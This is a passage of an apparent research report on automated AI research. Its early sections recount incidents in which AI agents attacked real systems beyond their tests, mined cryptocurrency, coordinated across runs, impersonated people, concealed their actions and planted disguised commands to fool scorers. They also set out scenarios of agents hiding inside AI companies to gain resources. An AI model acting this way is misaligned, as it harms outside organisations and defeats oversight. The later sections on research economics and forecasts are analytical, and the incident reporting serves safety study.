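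Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to think that everything was simulated. By September the company had decided that the behaviour was misaligned. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

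Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In its July report, it said that none of the models in the first three incidents had copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape. These models used unauthorised access to finish an exercise, and there is no sign that keeping it was a goal.

Meta said its models had also entered real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

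A separate incident at UK AISI did involve concealment. To test the limits of what the models could do, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it created false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, and said it was unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real.

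### Agents that took compute

The clearest case of an agent using compute for an unassigned purpose happened during training. Researchers at Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train a model called ROME to write software and use tools when the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. At first they suspected an outside attacker or a configuration mistake, but the alerts kept returning. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

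*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an AI agent that opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The paper calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The researchers then wrote training examples meant to discourage it.

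The mining differs from the Anthropic incidents because it did nothing for the assigned task. The agent may have been seeking money for itself, though the researchers did not show that it had any plan for the money. It may also have started a mining program because it had learned a common pattern from the large amount of code it was trained on. The account omits how much compute the agent diverted and how often, so it shows that an agent can do this but gives little evidence of why.

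OpenAI's incident was far larger. OpenAI was running many agents in separate tests, and they found ways to communicate and use the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they pooled work and computing power across runs, so that one agent could continue where another had stopped. Cotra, one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, put the number of agents at about 1,200, of which 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

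Most of this effort went into tests that the agents could not pass honestly. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer but looked for ways to fool the scorer because they thought it would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

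Some agents then went beyond their own tasks: they gained access and collected information that might be useful to the group later, and some of them risked failing their own tests to help others. This is probably the best real example so far of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, although it began with agents trying to get a good score. Other agents refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics.

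OpenAI attributed the behaviour to four problems: cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It called the incident a "warning shot" and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Cotra was especially worried that agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records she and her colleagues studied contained a disguised command. The agents were trying to mislead the automatic scorer, but the same methods could also mislead a person.

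### Why ability does not show inclination

Researchers running a replication test tell the model to try to copy itself, so a model with a high score may still never start by itself. A model can also start by itself and fail, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to obtain money.

The incidents are better evidence of what models are inclined to do, but they came from unusual situations. The models had instructions to attack something, the tasks were very hard or impossible, and the developers had removed safeguards that their products normally have. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during these tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, many of them from other kinds of test and from training, and found no other incident as serious as the four.

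How inclined a model is to act this way therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before taking such an action, the two newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is unclear how often they would act this way in a real environment.

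Even a rare tendency to seek resources matters with so many agents. If one run in a million led to a serious attempt to gain resources, 481 million runs would include hundreds of attempts. These would matter more if the agents wanted resources for the long term. METR said in June 2026 that it knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, though agents routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. The incidents disclosed since then make the overstepping look more serious, but in most of them the agents were still trying to complete a test or help other agents complete one.

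### Taking resources or receiving them

An AI system could gain control of large resources by taking them without permission, or a company could give its agents steadily larger budgets and more authority. The world's supply of chips and electricity limits both routes.

AI agents could start by taking resources, since that doesn't require anyone's trust. Agents have already done this briefly at Alibaba and OpenAI, and they may do it just to pass a test. In August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. It would not have to earn money, because the company would unknowingly pay for its electricity and chips.

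But stolen resources are hard to keep. METR found that agents made basic mistakes when they had to stay hidden, and one mistake can be enough to start an investigation. OpenAI and Hugging Face both noticed the July attack within days, although OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. Companies have strengthened their defences since then. On the open internet, a system would have to meet all five needs at once, and chip owners could refuse to rent to it once they knew what it was.

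Companies are already giving AI systems resources. OpenAI's internal coding agents use a fast-growing share of its research compute, and Andon Labs says it wants to prepare for organisations run entirely by AI. A company has good reason to give an agent more compute if the agent uses it well, and a single failure does not end the arrangement. Agents have done poorly at running real shops but perform better in AI research, which is a reason to expect companies to give them resources sooner in AI research than in business generally.

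Small, temporary thefts have therefore come early, but large and lasting control of resources seems more likely to begin with grants. Grants alone would not complete the transition, because a company that pays an agent's bills can stop. It would have less reason to stop if the agent earned more than it cost, and an agent that could do so reliably would be close to supporting itself.

The two routes could also combine. Cotra fears a sequence in which a small group of agents first hides inside an AI company. As the company keeps buying chips, training better models and handing over more of its work to AI, the group gains influence over those models and that work. Most of the group's resources would then come from people who believed they were giving them to an AI system they controlled.

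## Data on what limits AI research

What AI systems could achieve with chips, whether stolen or provided by a company, depends on numbers that the growth models do not determine. The most important are how quickly AI research gets harder and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Researchers have tried to estimate both from the industry's past, but they have little data.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

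Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold. The returns parameter, r, can still be far above the threshold of 1 even as ideas get much harder to find. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5.

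The usual estimates for AI software come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They fitted Jones's model to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input and existing estimates of software efficiency as the output. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The uncertainty is large enough that plausible values include 1.

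A count of language papers leaves out relevant work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique commonly used in the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second input, OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, and Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute made up two-thirds of research spending. With software efficiency tripling each year, this gives an r of about 0.95. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI built on, so the true r is higher if academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did.

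The tripling is doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho found estimates for pretraining that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for all of training was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Agreement between published estimates may also be weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two of three similar estimates concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running it.

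The next table uses Ho's range in the OpenAI calculation. The last column multiplies r by one-third, the weight of labour in the Cobb-Douglas form if companies divide their spending efficiently. A value above 1 in that column means software progress would accelerate on a constant supply of chips.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r × weight of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
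| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The same adjustment puts all the estimates based on papers below 1. So r is probably high enough for an explosion if only labour matters, but probably too low if compute has two-thirds of the weight. How easily labour can replace compute therefore matters at least as much as r.

### Why the same purchases support opposite answers

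Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between staff and compute, using data on what the companies bought. Wages have risen relative to the price of compute. The more easily a company can replace staff with compute, the more compute per employee it should buy in response. The size of this response gives σ, the ease of substitution. Extra labour can keep making up for a shortage of compute only if σ is at least 1.

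The first estimate of σ, from 27 observations that each covered one company in one year, was 2.58. The second estimate replaced computation with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

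Suppose, for example, that wages double, the price of computation falls by 90%, the largest training run grows 100-fold, and a company responds by using 60 times as much research compute per employee.

| | Counting computation | Counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls 20-fold | Rises 5-fold |
| Amount per employee | Rises 60-fold | Falls by 40% |
| σ | 1.4 | 0.3 |

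In the first column, the company bought far more of something that had become cheap, while in the second it cut back only a little on something that had become expensive. Which unit is right depends on whether small experiments can show what works in the largest models, and that can't be determined from the purchases alone.

A further weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the result badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The error could alter the result if the true ratio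 changed over the decade, but would do little harm if the ratio stayed constant.

Another argument against a strict limit draws on the history of computing. A commenter on Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagined AI companies with today's staff but only one person with an abacus for computing. A formula in which labour and compute substitute poorly for each other might imply that giving these companies modern chips would speed up progress only about fourfold, which is absurd. Compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour has grown by only three or four.

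However, the largest models grew enormously over the same period, so the number of frontier-sized experiments changed much less. Because labour and hardware grew together, it is hard to tell which was responsible for progress. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Greenblatt attributes algorithmic gains of three to four times a year to the equivalent of 1.6 times as much labour and four times as much hardware. If nearly all of the progress came from hardware, a surge in AI labour would add little.

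METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a tight limit now, but not against one that appears later. Newer theoretical work does not settle the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

### How much algorithmic progress came from scale

Where past efficiency gains came from helps show whether AI research needs large experiments. Ho and co-authors estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Even when they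 included published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain for small models was under 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance that both had to reach. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at 2023 scale. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

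If that is right, part of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from applying two old ideas with more and more compute. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat those gains. It might also overlook the next Transformer, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

The evidence is weaker than the 88% suggests. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation for the LSTM covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other advances since 2023.

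Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building them and paid for such methods. AI systems confined to a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be weak evidence of what those systems could find.

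Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of public model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold, and the two gains were mostly independent. They caution that careful filtering may help large models less, and that much of the benefit of newer designs was to make larger training runs possible.

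This has mixed implications for the feedback loop. Filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028. But AI agents can easily use small models to test many ways of choosing data. They can also build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and these tasks don't depend on new web pages.

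### Experiments that could separate labour from compute

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run trials instead of re-analysing the same records. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring the contributions of data and algorithms separately.

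The first trial would be informative because the models predict different results. Suppose one group has the usual staff but a tenth of the usual compute. With equal weights on staff and compute, the Cobb-Douglas form predicts 32% of a normal group's output, while the CES form with σ at ½ predicts 18%. Research output varies so much that telling these apart would take many teams or a long time. The company would also have to let good researchers work with too few chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human teams with AI agents, which would be cheaper and closer to what the models describe.

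In September 2026, they still listed the randomised trial as something AI companies could do. Parts of the programme exist on a small scale: Patel and Han have separated data from model design, and Gundlach and colleagues have compared methods at different sizes. In a related METR test in July, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less, but they gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars. This suggests that adding AI labour of the same quality soon stops producing easy improvements. But the agents' results came from a single run, and their budget covered both their running costs and the chips for experiments, so the test can't separate the effect of labour from that of compute.

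A trial at frontier scale would need enough chips for a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that many, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI labour were already overcoming these limits, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked in public records for a change of pace around January 2026, the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

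In computer security, disclosures of vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of those 39. For cURL, a program for transferring data, the number rose from 9 to 36 by late June. The number rated above low severity also rose, from 2 to 14. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, perhaps because attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

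METR judged that an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of important papers may not have increased. AI had helped solve three problems on established lists, one of them only partly. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which came after the study, makes the case for an acceleration much stronger.

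The seven series on algorithms bear most directly on AI research, and none showed a clear acceleration. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. METR found only five contributions credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish, a chess program, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. METR found this puzzling because AI systems had recently set records on several optimisation problems at little cost.

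One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Some algorithms may also be harder for AI to improve. For AI training, secrecy is at least as plausible an explanation, because a company that finds a more efficient method has little reason to enter it in a public contest. The flat public record is therefore weak evidence against METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. It is better evidence that cheap access to capable models doesn't by itself speed up every kind of research.

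### Chips, electricity and money

A loop that runs mainly on software could start on chips a company already has. A shortage of new chips would slow it, and how much again depends on how well labour replaces compute. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The table assumes that a company planned to expand its research compute at that rate, and compares its research after a year with what the plan would have allowed.

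| What goes wrong | Compute below plan | Delay in reaching the planned compute | Research slower, equal weights | Research slower, no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled projects remove a tenth of capacity | 10% | 1 month | 5% | 10% |
| Financing problems halve new purchases | 35% | 4 months | 19% | 35% |
| No new chips or power for a year | 70% | 12 months | 45% | 70% |

Local opposition has so far been closest to the first row. In the United States, residents' objections led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. But the opposition is growing. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of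 41 local measures in ten states in November, and nearly all went against the industry.

Electricity could cause longer delays, because a company can't quickly replace a site that already has a large power connection and permits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that one gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, which also reports that financing and building it can take years. Power problems would therefore affect the later stages of a loop more than its first months.

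The Information also describes capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that it is not, after tracing nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion. Lenders had committed $34.5 billion for chips alone. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the part without this protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest.

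AI shares then fell, with the PHLX index of chip companies losing a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't remove chips that are already running, and Anthropic's lenders had agreed to release about $24 billion by summer 2027 as the equipment arrived. The fall is more likely to affect the next round of deals, especially if suppliers become less willing to guarantee them. If it halved purchases for a year, the second row suggests it would delay compute by about four months without ending the loop.

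Even if chip production stopped growing, the leading developers could expand by outbidding other users, since most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. They could also move chips from customers to research, which would speed up research now but reduce the revenue that pays for the next chips. Customers may already have too little capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was falling behind demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages.

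## Surveys and forecasts of when it will happen

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers during 2027. The forecasts differ partly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because the panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation rather than AI research alone.

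### Current forecasts, sorted by milestone

Leaders of AI companies have mostly given dates for broad milestones. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely to come true. Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg said in December 2025 that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can, by 2028. In January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. OpenAI has set a date for a milestone more closely related to AI directing its own training. In October 2025 it set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman said the company might fail completely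 at this goal.

The table matches these and other forecasts to the nearest milestone on the ladder from the start of this report. "Coding" means a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

| Nearest milestone | Who, and what exactly | Made | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
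| Coding | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2030 |
| Coding | Brendan Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: Automated Coder | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI leads research | Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz: Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | November 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| AI leads research or trains its successor | OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | Goal of March 2028 |
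| AI trains its successor | Dario Amodei: one generation builds the next | January 2026 | Perhaps one to two years |
| AI trains its successor | Clark: a frontier model trains its successor autonomously | Spring 2026 | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| AI trains its successor | Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz: near full automation | November 2026 | Plausibly end of 2027 |
| AI trains its successor | Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
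| AI obtains its own resources | Ajeya Cotra: AI population that can survive and grow without people | 2026 | Plausible within five to ten years |
| Broader than AI research | Anthropic: "powerful AI" | 2025 | By early 2027 |
| Broader than AI research | Cotra: superintelligence | November 2026 | Within a year on a naive extrapolation |
| Broader than AI research | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than top experts at virtually everything | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
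| Broader than AI research | Shane Legg: "minimal AGI" | December 2025 | 50% by 2028 |
| Broader than AI research | Demis Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities | January 2026 | 50% by end of decade |
| Broader than AI research | Forecasting Research Institute: every mainly non-physical occupation | April to May 2026 | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

Forecasts of the same milestone still differ. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's April update gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by mid-2028 and a median date of early 2031. Clark puts the chance by the end of 2028 more than twice as high. Reporting only the commenter's median would hide the one-in-four chance they gave to full automation within about two years.

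Only some of the entries in the table are probabilities that someone could later score for accuracy. OpenAI's date is a target, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and impress investors. Cotra's date is an extrapolation that assumes acceleration at Anthropic continues to compound, and she calls it naive.

### Clark's forecast

Jack Clark's forecast is among the clearest, although he describes the milestone in two ways, first as a system that could "plausibly" build its successor autonomously and later as a frontier model able to train its successor. A system could meet the first description before anyone has tried to have it build a successor. Clark did not expect either milestone in 2026, but thought a smaller model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Frontier models are harder because they cost far more and take the work of many very capable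 people.

Clark's figures imply a 30% chance in 2027, another 30% in 2028, and 40% for later or never. He put less weight on 2027 because he thought AI research needed some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. He wrote before the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026, which weaken that reason, though they are better evidence of originality than of skill in choosing research problems. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, which people would have to fix with a new invention.

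Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he based the forecast mainly on public papers and products. People with more inside knowledge seem to agree that the milestone could be near. Scientific leaders and co-founders from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint statement, reprinted in Clark's newsletter, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They gave no date, but asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace.

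### How the AI Futures Project forecasts coding

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed public forecasting model. Its first version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does. In August 2026, the forecasters added two other methods.

One method uses revenue to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder and convert that revenue into a score on the index. However, revenue also depends on how much compute the company uses to serve customers and what it charges them.

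The forecasters prefer the other method, which extrapolates coding uplift. With no help from AI, uplift is 1, so they track the extra amount, uplift minus 1, and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

Time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table shows how the result changes with different estimates, counting from mid-August 2026.

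| Current uplift | Doubling time of the extra amount | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 12 months | 20 | Late 2030 |

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in spring 2026. The value of 1.04 is about the lowest that Kokotajlo found credible, based on METR's follow-up trial with open-source developers. In the full forecasting model, the median case requires an uplift of 32. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for an unusually large jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The surveys can still give a reasonable doubling time if staff always overestimate by the same proportion, but not if staff have become more enthusiastic. The 12-month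 row is an illustration, not one of the project's estimates.

Even very different estimates of current uplift move the forecast date for coding automation by less than three years, because the uplift grows exponentially. A slowdown in that growth could move the date much further. Someone who expects coding automation in the 2040s must think that the trend will break or that the last few coding tasks will be far harder than the rest.

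The full forecasting model also includes growth in staff and compute, the effect of AI on the pace of research, and the time needed to train a new AI model with better methods. The forecasting model produced very fast accelerations too often until *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added training time. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. Halstead's version gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which he thought overconfident and reduced to 80%. One of his concerns is that an AI model's honesty and reliability may improve more slowly than its technical skill, so people would have to keep checking its code. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the forecasting model and a shortage of training data.

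All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed it, the milestones could arrive much later even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

### Why the November forecast moved to 2027

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled changed the project's forecast more than any other single piece of evidence. In November the forecasters also turned from coding to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In Cotra's terms, this is roughly parity across all of AI research, measured against the best possible human staff. In August, Kokotajlo, the project's most aggressive forecaster, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

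Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much uplift each capability point adds | July or December 2027 |
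| Full forecasting model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so the forecasters think these methods may underestimate the pace of progress. The forecasters also cite Tom Davidson's toy model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The economists have not been able to confirm that software alone is enough.

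The five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely on METR's acceleration estimate, Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, and Anthropic's graph of task automation. Todd's dates come from the same graph, so they don't independently confirm the third row. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR's redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes, several of the dates would move later.

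The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. But in August even Kokotajlo's version had produced an acceleration that large in fewer than 4% of runs. The runs they kept therefore have extreme settings, and in a typical one AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. A surprise this large may mean the model has the wrong structure, in which case its most extreme runs are a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required a factor of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

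The assumption about taste has some support. Halstead reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in Anthropic's own test, its models were much weaker than researchers at moments when the researchers had chosen well. The date depends heavily on which of these results better represents the decisions that guide a research programme.

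The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They had not settled on why their earlier model was wrong. Their forecast date moved by more than a year in under three months, which shows that they respond to evidence, but also that another surprise could move it by a similar amount.

### What AI researchers expect of their own work

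Interviews can show why researchers disagree, even when they produce no median date. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people, out of 182 invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August or September 2025. Field and his colleagues found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Eleven participants worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, and nine were academics.

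Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and usually expected coming up with them to be harder. Two of these participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

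Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have an advantage because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. One also recalled arguments from two and four years earlier that had turned out to be false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics have a different incentive. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks looking like a crackpot.

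Someone can doubt that AI will get all the way to directing its own training and still expect it to do part of that work soon. One doctoral student thought current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find ways of making pretraining significantly more efficient within one or two years, which would be by autumn 2027. AI could do this while people still chose the larger research directions.

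The study does not show what share of AI researchers hold each view, because people who work on the subject were more likely to be invited and probably more likely to accept. Field developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research broadly, as AI that contributes meaningfully to frontier models, a standard that some companies have arguably already met. A participant who expected AI to meet that standard soon might still have thought it was decades away from building its successor without human help.

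### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, questions the same AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) over three years. This makes it easier to see how their views change. The medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters come from the panel's eighth round. The superforecasters' date was earlier even though they are often more cautious about AI than experts.

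Panellists had to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, so the medians are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance of arrival by 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. The expert's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is then 35%, so their median without the assumption is later than 2050.

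The panel's definition requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the forecast date depends on the last occupation AI masters. AI research may be one of the first, because companies spend heavily on automating it and can test much of the work by computer. A panellist could therefore expect automated AI research in 2035 and still answer 2050. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would put the two dates much closer together, since automated researchers would soon help AI master the other occupations.

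In an earlier round, panellists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match for actual progress. The institute at first mistakenly reported these predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios, and later corrected its report. If everyone expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", the average answer is 25%, but this doesn't mean anyone thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening.

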